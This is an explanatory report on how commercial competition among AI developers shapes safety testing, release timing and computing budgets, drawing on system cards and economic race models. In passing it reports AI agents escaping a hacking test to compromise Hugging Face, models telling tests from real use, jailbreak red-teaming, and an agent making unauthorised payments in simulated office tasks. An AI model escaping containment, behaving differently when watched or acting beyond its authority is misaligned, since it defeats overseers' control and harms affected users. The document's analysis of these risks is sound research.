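# How competition between AI developers affects safety: commercial incentives, public trust, and closed and open rivals

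## Who the developers are and what safety work they do

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. As of December 2026, five Western companies and a handful of Chinese ones make up most of the field. They compete for customers, investors, staff and the lead in capability. They mostly decide for themselves how long to test a new model, what to stop it from doing and how much to publish about its faults. This safety work takes time and computing power, and sometimes reduces sales. People disagree about whether competition leads developers to do more or less of it, and the answer may differ for different kinds of safety work.

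### The developers

A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Most large developers now offer both.

- OpenAI sells the ChatGPT assistant, the coding agent Codex and paid access to its GPT models for other companies' software. Its strongest models are closed, though OpenAI has also released open-weight models under the name gpt-oss.
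- Anthropic sells its Claude models to consumers and businesses. They are closed.
- Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, builds the closed Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Institute* page also lists a family of open models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models. The closed Muse Wonder models run personal and professional agents, as Riley reported in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026). Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, in the same week.
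- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, sells access to its closed Grok models. It competes partly on price, as Wheatley reported in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).
- Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek are prominent Chinese makers of open-weight models (Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek). They publish weights and also sell access to models that they host themselves. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reckons that until that October more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western ones.

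### From closed to open

Releasing weights changes what safety work is possible. The developer of a closed model can watch requests, block some of them and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this. Meta explains in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training for this reason. The model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, where Meta can't see how people use it. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta recommends that users add their own guardrails.

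The extra training seems to have reduced capability only slightly. Lambert thinks that Muse Spark Open is probably a safety-tuned copy of an earlier closed model, Muse Spark 1.2, and that the tuning lowered its score on a widely used index of model ability by about one point. This is an outsider's inference, but it is one of the few public estimates of how much such training reduces capability.

Open weights alone do not make a model open source. A fully open-source model also comes with its training code and data, under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Muse Spark Open's licence requires companies to display "Built with Muse" on their products, and those with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement. It also limits users to a list of acceptable uses, which Lambert says is enough to disqualify it as open source. Meta's smaller Muse Glimmer is closer to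 open source. Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that its weights carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Developers decide how open to make each model, sometimes late. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### One model from training to release

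GPT-6 Astra, a closed model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI published a good deal about the safety work and some of what it cost. Nearly all of this is the company's own account. Outside organisations ran some of the tests, but OpenAI published those results too.

Developers do some of their safety work during training. A model first learns from a very large body of data, and then from reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. OpenAI adjusted both stages to make Astra more likely to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions. In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke out and compromised Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Astra was not involved, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier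 training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its systems. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28.

OpenAI required Astra to pass a set of behaviour tests and go through a period of restricted use before its own staff could use the model widely as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the company paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security rules, so these measures affected its own researchers first.

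Developers next run capability tests, which measure how much harm someone could do with a model if they tried. They compare the results with a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

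For hacking, OpenAI's top level is "Critical". A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used web browser to attack and no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level, and so bound itself to stronger safeguards and a later release. (The rating also advertises a very capable model, so it was not pure sacrifice.)

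A low score would have been harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous capability.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, often with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around its refusals. OpenAI says one part of its automated red-teaming took 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single A100 chip for about 23 years. That figure includes only the computing time for Astra, the model being tested, and not for the models that attacked it. The testing found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with hacking, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside firms then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

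The safeguards on a finished model include its trained refusals and separate programs, called classifiers, that scan conversations and block dangerous answers. Their drawbacks largely affect honest customers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but let through 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99%. The effect is far larger in computer security, where defenders often write a trial attack to check that a flaw is real. Standard Astra, the version available to security firms that haven't been vetted, completed 2.4% of tasks of this kind, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%.

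Anthropic handled the same trade-off by selling one model under two names. Its system card describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 as the version without those safeguards, for a few trusted partners. When a safeguard triggers, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never switch to the older model. The essay also describes the filters as quite sensitive, and frustrating for users who trigger them.

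Developers release a model with a system card, a document that reports its tests, known risks and safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's card for those models at more than 200 pages. A candid card takes staff time and loses the developer some good publicity. Anthropic reported in its Fable 5 card that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) put one of Astra's unflattering results in its headline the day after release. The timing of these reports also matters. Meta published a model card with Muse Spark Open but promised the full evaluation report for later, by which time anyone could have downloaded the weights.

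OpenAI released Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users followed within days. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Developers stage releases to catch problems while few people are exposed. Waiting costs OpenAI revenue, because customers who do not yet have access are not paying the $50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output listed in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. OpenAI says it had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks.

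The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the model is on sale. OpenAI runs a system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop a task that seems to go beyond what the user asked for. The system has gaps in its coverage, and OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the system intervenes. OpenAI acknowledges a "significant compute cost" in its *Safety overview* (2026), and it also warned customers that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

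### Two claims about competition

The developer pays for safety work, but much of the danger from skipping it falls on other people. The developer does not count this share of the danger, called the hazard externality, when deciding how much safety work to do. This is why some people claim that competition makes developers cut safety work, since a company that spends several extra weeks on testing may lose customers to one that does not.

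In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, along with leaders at Google, called for slower development. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin (2026) argues that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from restraint but each fears being the only one to show it. Martin adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week of the announcements.

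The opposite claim is that developers compete on safety because customers want models they can rely on. OpenAI advertised Astra as the most intelligent and "aligned" model in the world, where "aligned" means that it does what people intend. Deutscher reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) that xAI also promoted safety improvements with a new Grok. This advertising is weak evidence about the companies' actual safety work, but it suggests that they expect safety to attract customers.

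Both claims could be true, but of different kinds of safety work. In simulated office tasks that OpenAI designed to invite mistakes, Astra did something harmful and unintended, such as making an unauthorised payment, 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A business will pay for that improvement. It has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, and some reason to resent one that blocks its own chemists. If so, competition would reward developers for reducing harmful mistakes in office work but put pressure on them to weaken the filter.

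OpenAI delayed Astra, a valuable product, for weeks in a crowded market, which is hard to reconcile with the crudest version of the first claim. But it did so after a serious incident of its own, and nobody outside the company can tell how long it would have waited without rivals.

### Whose trust matters

Users trust a developer when they believe that its products work as promised and that it is honest about their faults. Customers can check part of this themselves. For example, Anthropic gave some customers early access to Fable 5 and published the results of their tests. But customers have no comparable way to check the model's defences against being used in a biological attack.

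Trust between rival developers depends on what each expects the others to do unobserved. Martin describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. System cards provide little of that assurance because developers publish them when a model is released, and a rival deciding whether to pause would need to know about training still under way.

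Governments have to judge whether a developer describes its own tests accurately and whether rivals who promise restraint will keep to it. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Governments can also test models directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined Astra, but it had limited time and could not finish testing the model as an agent, the kind of use in which the Hugging Face incident occurred.

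## Economic models of a race between developers

How much safety work a developer does depends partly on what it would gain by being first and how much of the danger it would bear itself. Economists have built models that quantify both, though most of the numbers are assumptions. Their results differ on some important points, including whether more developers make a race more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal statement of the problem. Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do, but safety work slows it down. The team with the most capability left after subtracting its safety work wins, and a disaster is more likely the less safety work the winner did. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, according to the restatement of the model in *Safe Transformative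 AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). If there is no disaster, a losing team's payoff depends on its "enmity", or how much it minds a rival's success, so teams with no enmity have no reason to cut safety work to go faster.

Each team that cuts safety work pushes the others to do the same. This stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In *Racing to the precipice*, more teams or more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely at this equilibrium, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information about rivals can also raise the risk, because a leader that knows its lead is narrow can see that it has little room for safety work.

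### Releasing early or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when developers release products that might be unsafe. The model has two developers, each with one product, and two periods. In the first period, each developer can release its product or hold it back for beta testing, a trial before general release. If a developer releases its product, everyone knows by the end of the period whether it is safe, and the developer withdraws it if it isn't. Beta testing never finds a safe product unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one, and only the developer sees the result. The two products may share flaws because developers build their models in similar ways, in which case one developer's release also gives the other some information about its own product.

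In this model, developers that release at the same time split the market equally. A developer that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market after the rival arrives, and the first-mover advantage is the share above half. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect such an advantage. Users' prompts and corrections help improve a model, a developer with a better model can use it to build the next, and customers find it hard to replace an agent that has learned their habits. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage from user data may be weak where learning soon levels off.

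To separate out the effect of competition, they begin with a developer that has no rival. It weighs its profit from a safe product against its liability, the part of the harm from an unsafe one that it has to pay for. Society has to count the rest of the harm as well (the hazard externality), along with what customers gain. The developer and society favour the same decision if

(total harm − liability) ÷ liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit

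where consumer surplus is the value that customers get beyond what they pay.

Suppose a safe product brings a profit of 10 and a consumer surplus of 30, and an unsafe one causes harm of 400. The right liability is 100, because the developer then gets a quarter of the benefits (10 of 40) and bears a quarter of the harm (100 of 400). With one period and no testing, it would release the product only if the chance of its being unsafe was below 1 in 11, or about 9%, which is also the right cut-off for society. A developer that had to pay the full 400 would hold back anything with more than a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, and customers would lose products worth having. One that had to pay only 20 would release products with up to a 33% chance of being unsafe. The right liability grows with the harm, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so this rule is hardest to apply to the largest catastrophes.

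Setting liability correctly does not prevent a race once a rival appears. In this example, the profit is still 10 and the liability 100. Each product independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, beta testing catches every unsafe product, and both periods count equally. Early release then loses money on average, since a 90% chance of earning 10 is worth 9 and a 10% chance of paying 100 costs 10. Testing gives the same information without the loss, so developers that decided jointly would both wait. The table shows what happens if they decide separately. Each figure is one developer's expected payoff over both periods, calculated by putting these numbers into the formulas of Choi and colleagues.

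| Share kept by a lone first mover | Both wait | It releases early, rival waits | It waits, rival releases early | Both release early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4.95 | 4.36 | 4.55 | 4.45 | Both wait |
| 60% | 4.95 | 4.76 | 4.14 | 4.45 | Either both wait or both release early |
| 70% | 4.95 | 5.57 | 3.33 | 4.45 | Both release early |

If a first mover keeps 70% of the market, each developer does better by releasing early whatever the other does. Both release early, and each ends up with 4.45 instead of 4.95. This is a race to the bottom, because they would have agreed to wait if they could decide jointly. The chance that at least one unsafe product reaches the public rises from zero to 19%.

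At 60% there are two equilibria, because each developer prefers to do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival waits, waiting yields 4.95 and releasing 4.76. If the rival releases, releasing yields 4.45 and waiting 4.14. Both developers do better if both wait, but fear of missing out can keep them in the worse equilibrium. Releasing is more attractive when the rival also releases because the two split the customers and therefore the expected loss, so each loses 0.5 instead of 1, while the market share at stake later stays the same. This assumes that harm is proportional to a developer's number of customers, which is reasonable for an agent that makes unauthorised payments but much less so for a model that helps one person make a pathogen. Fear of missing out would be weaker for the second kind of harm.

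The prisoner's dilemma that Martin described corresponds to the 70% row, where a developer that promised to wait would gain by breaking its word. In the 60% row, each developer would only need to convince the other that it was going to wait. So the size of the first-mover advantage affects what kind of agreement could work, as well as whether there is a race.

In this version of the model, the gain from releasing first is the extra market share, multiplied by the later profit and by the chance that both products are safe. If the rival's product is unsafe, there is no rival to keep out. At a 60% market share, the gain is 0.1 × 10 × 0.81, or about 0.8. A race to the bottom is certain if the gain exceeds the expected loss from early release, which is 1 here, and possible if it exceeds half of that loss. Shared flaws make a race more likely because they raise the chance that both products are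 safe. If the two products had identical flaws, that chance would rise from 81% to 90%.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make developers too slow, if each hopes to learn from the other's launch. Suppose the two products have identical flaws, the chance that they are unsafe is 14%, beta testing catches only three quarters of unsafe products, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. A developer that releases early while its rival waits then loses 0.24 on average. The rival, which enters only if the product proves safe, makes 3.44. If both wait, each makes 1.24. Neither wants to go first, even though together they would make 3.2 if at least one released early and only about 2.5 if neither did.

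Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The argument depends on release being a fairly low-risk experiment, in which the developer can end the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. They point out that early release loses its value as a source of information if the developer cannot withdraw the product. The argument therefore does not apply to open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and it applies poorly to any permanent harm.

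As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the typical problem changes from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry. Above a certain chance, no developer would release early, with or without a rival. That threshold is 73% in a version of the model where liability equals profit. Better testing does not steadily reduce either problem, because it gives developers more reason to wait both individually and as a group. The gap between what they do and what they would agree to do can therefore widen.

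Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages, for example through public support for open-weight models, and encouraging developers to build their systems in more varied ways. They think direct rules on release may also be necessary, because fear of missing out can cause a race even when the first-mover advantage is modest. However, their model assumes that developers are identical and can find out whether a product is safe but cannot spend money to make it safer.

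### The number of developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Developers can work on safety only by using resources that would otherwise go toward speed. Speed improves a developer's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work delays AGI but lowers the chance that it leads to catastrophe.

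Dividing the same total resources among more developers makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each developer puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Once the number of developers passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for each of them, but they still race.

Dziuda explains why in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe hits every developer whether or not it took part, so each "may as well participate" and hope to win. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose that winning is worth 50 to a developer if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe costs every developer 100, and that AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. Even the winner then has an expected loss of 10 (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10). But a developer that drops out has an expected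 loss of 40, because its rivals carry on. If it stays in as one of three equal competitors, it also has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize with an expected value of 30 (0.6 × 50), which reduces its expected loss to 30.

The arithmetic assumes that the race would be just as dangerous without this developer. If its departure slowed the others or gave them more time for safety work, dropping out would look better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a separate model, reaches a similar conclusion about racing at a negative expected value, and attributes such racing to developers' fear of coming second. It cites reports that major AI laboratories closed safety teams, but these are weak evidence of what the companies expect to gain, because companies reorganise for many reasons.

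The result may help explain why heads of AI companies warn about the danger of AI and ask for regulation, yet keep building it. Bueno de Mesquita notes in the UChicago Harris article that an industry-wide rule can serve a developer's own interests, because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A call for regulation is therefore poor evidence of a developer's motives, good or bad.

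In the model, giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of developers is above or below the critical number. When there are only a few developers, extra resources can make AGI safer because each can invest in both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in that case. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. One developer can also help by credibly committing to a slower and safer pace, since its rivals should then slow down too.

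Consolidation is a drastic policy, and the theoretical case for it is not settled. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), from a year earlier, uses a different model and finds the opposite effect. Players in the model choose how recklessly to pursue a prize. The danger arises as soon as there are two players, but adding more makes them less reckless. All choose the same level of recklessness, even if some value the prize more than others. Polborn is an author of both papers, so the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions. Economists have no general result that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

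### How much faster developers go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much competition speeds up AI developers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and each developer chooses how much to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership.

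Going more slowly gives safety research more time. In the baseline, each month of it reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8%. But going slowly also means spending longer with models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month. In the baseline it is large when developers are going fast and shrinks as they slow down. A developer slows down until the value of another month falls to a minimum that Gan calls the hurdle:

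Nr + κ(N−1)Π ÷ (Π + NB)

N is the number of developers, and r is the cost of receiving the same money a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. If developers decided jointly, their hurdle, the safety gain they require for each month of delay, would be r. A developer that decides for itself pays the whole cost of its delay but counts only its own share of the safety benefit, which protects all N developers, so its hurdle is Nr. The extra (N−1)r is the hazard externality.

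The rest of the formula comes from the contest for the prize. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and is the model's version of the first-mover advantage. At the baseline value of 0.075 a month, a developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. N−1 is the number of rivals a developer can take the prize from, and Π ÷ (Π + NB) is the prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake. The contest part of the formula disappears if the developers decide jointly, because one of them gets the prize however fast they all go.

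If the prize is worth three times as much as each business, the hurdle for two developers is 0.5 + 7.5 × 3/5, or 5.0% a month. They accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.05. Cumulative hazard is the danger added up over the whole period, and a value of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The hurdle rises to 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6, or 8.3%, for three developers and to 1.25 + 7.5 × 4 × 3/8, or 12.5%, for five.

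| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all developers | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Five developers racing | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

With three developers, racing takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, while following a common rule takes 69 months and has a 5.8% chance. Both figures for the race are inputs that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan calls the result a scenario. The model's contribution is the comparison with the common rule.

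That rule is extreme, since it almost stops capability research. The period still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever developers do. By then it has grown about 2,900 times larger, and developers that had nearly stopped improving their products might struggle to pay for that growth. Under a milder rule that delays the end by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. Gan chooses the common rule to suit the developers, leaving out harm to everyone else, which would favour going more slowly, and customers' gains from better models, which would favour going faster.

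### How much of the race the prize explains

Gan next asks how much of the difference comes from the contest and how much from the hazard externality. The answer depends on which is removed first, because the two multiply each other. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. Neither order is the correct one, and the contest's average share across the two is 65%.

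The size of the contest effect partly follows from an assumption. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, calculated that the value of a month at that speed is 8.3%, and chose κ to make the hurdle match, rather than estimating κ from how customers or markets behave. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest had to account for the other 7.5. The calibration also cannot separate κ from the size of the prize, because the match depends only on their combined effect. If κ were half as large, the developers would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

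If delay is this valuable and developers still race at this speed, something other than impatience and the hazard externality must be pushing them. It could be a prize for the winner, or developers may think the chance of catastrophe at full speed is much lower than 75%. When Gan sets that chance to 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 11.8%, developers would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even with no prize.

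Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median estimates of the risk of 5 to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than a general estimate. But a developer that believed the surveys would behave much like one that was desperate for the prize, and an outside observer could not use the model to tell them apart. Removing the prize would do little to slow a developer that simply disagreed about the risk.

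A single cautious developer can do less to improve safety in this model than in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one of three developers adopts the very low level of research in the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is a little over a quarter of the improvement from binding all three. With four developers, rivals would even respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up, unless the prize were worth more than eight times as much as each developer's business.

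More safety research also helps less than expected. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the danger at any given speed fell, so the developers raced harder, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%. With the same safety share under a common rule, it was 4.1%. In this model, publishing every finding immediately would remove the reason to race. The White House accord of September 2026 would leave that reason in place because it sets no limit on speed.

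In Gan's model, each developer chooses one level of research and keeps to it. Real developers can react to each other, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models this with two developers that can pause or speed up at any time.

### A race between volunteers

The main models above assume that developers work out their best choice and make it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race instead. They recruited 338 participants online, paired them and told each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice, and then saw what the other had chosen. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 if the rival chose Safe and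 2 if the rival also chose Unsafe. A player who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6 in the same two cases. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it.

At the end, a player could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who always chose Unsafe and won would lose everything nine times out of ten.

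Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group (the 10% group was a later addition). Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Participants chose Unsafe often in every group, including the one where it was most likely to ruin them.

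The positive findings come from unplanned analyses. The most robust is that people copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later. These are correlations within the players' shared history, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as the effect of one move on the next.

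The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when first-round choices were excluded. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

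Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the rules of the game suggest a simpler reason. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so someone who was far behind and expected to lose could choose Unsafe, earn more in every round and risk nothing.

They also simulated a population that used four simple strategies and learned from success. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation matched the experiment best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so the match is only weak evidence that people used these strategies.

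The experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing alone. The game also had no hazard externality, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment does give some evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, at least when playing for small sums against a stranger.

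### What nobody has measured

The models depend heavily on the first-mover advantage, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. In the example based on Choi and colleagues, raising the first mover's share from 55% to 70% changed both developers from patient to reckless. Developers hold most of the customer records that would help measure this advantage. Those records could show how many customers leave an early leader when a better model arrives, or how many OpenAI lost by delaying GPT-6 Astra for several weeks.

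It is also unclear how similar the flaws in different developers' systems are. In Choi and colleagues' model, this similarity affects both the pressure to release and how much a developer can learn by watching a rival. Outside researchers could partly measure it by trying the same jailbreaks and difficult tasks on several companies' systems, but flaws that appear only after months of real use would be harder to compare.

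The value of delay is the most uncertain estimate. Gan's figure of 8% less danger for each month of safety research comes from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that government caps on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. If safety research were three quarters as productive as Gan assumes, the three racing developers would spend 95% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 89%. If they learned nothing by waiting, delay would only prolong the danger, and even developers under a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

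## How revenue and investors affect safety decisions

In economic models of a race, money is mostly a prize for the winner. Real developers also need it every month for chips, electricity and staff, and they get much of it from investors who expect rapid growth. The need for revenue and investment can affect how long a developer can afford to hold a product back, how much computing power it leaves for safety research and what it trains its models to do.

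### Capital needs and share sales

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, nearly 20% below its target, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, which would last a little over five months at that rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that revenue had barely moved in two months, largely because of the disappointing debut of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. If so, one weak release can hurt a developer within weeks, which is a reason to release better models, though not necessarily sooner.

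Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's prospectus and press reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, and $131 billion in cash on hand. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The sum was a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

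But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, the company gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion by 2030. Commitments this large make it more expensive to delay a product, because the developer still has to pay for the chips.

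OpenAI has given safety as a reason to put off its IPO. In September 2026, Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He argued that OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. This is plausible, since a listed company's share price would immediately show what investors thought of a delay.

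However, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Ma notes that the New York Times reported in June that the company was leaning towards 2027, partly because SpaceX shares had tumbled soon after its IPO. In August, before Altman gave safety as the reason, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Safety may have decided the matter, or it may only have been the most attractive of several reasons, and OpenAI would have waited in either case.

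By December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told staff in a memo that their most important measure was now "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. Constantin, describing Bloomberg's report of the memo, adds that Brockman asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan six months ahead instead of two years.

In Gan's model, greater impatience alone would not speed up a race much. If all three developers doubled the rate at which they discount future money, the safety gain they require for each month of delay would rise only from 8.3% to 9.0%. The memo may have more effect on which projects staff propose. Making an office agent less likely to send an unauthorised payment could bring in revenue within six months, but research on how to control much more capable models probably would not.

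### How developers divide their computing power

A developer uses the same kinds of chips to serve customers, improve its models and study their safety. Serving customers brings in money now, and capability research should bring it in later. Safety research may never do so directly, which makes it the easiest of the three to postpone when chips are scarce. However, some safety work also makes a model easier to sell.

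Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with $2 billion going to serving customers and $5 billion to research and development. The estimate does not separate safety research from other research, and the 5% that Gan assigns to safety research is an assumption.

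The best-known promise of a fixed share of computing power ended badly. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

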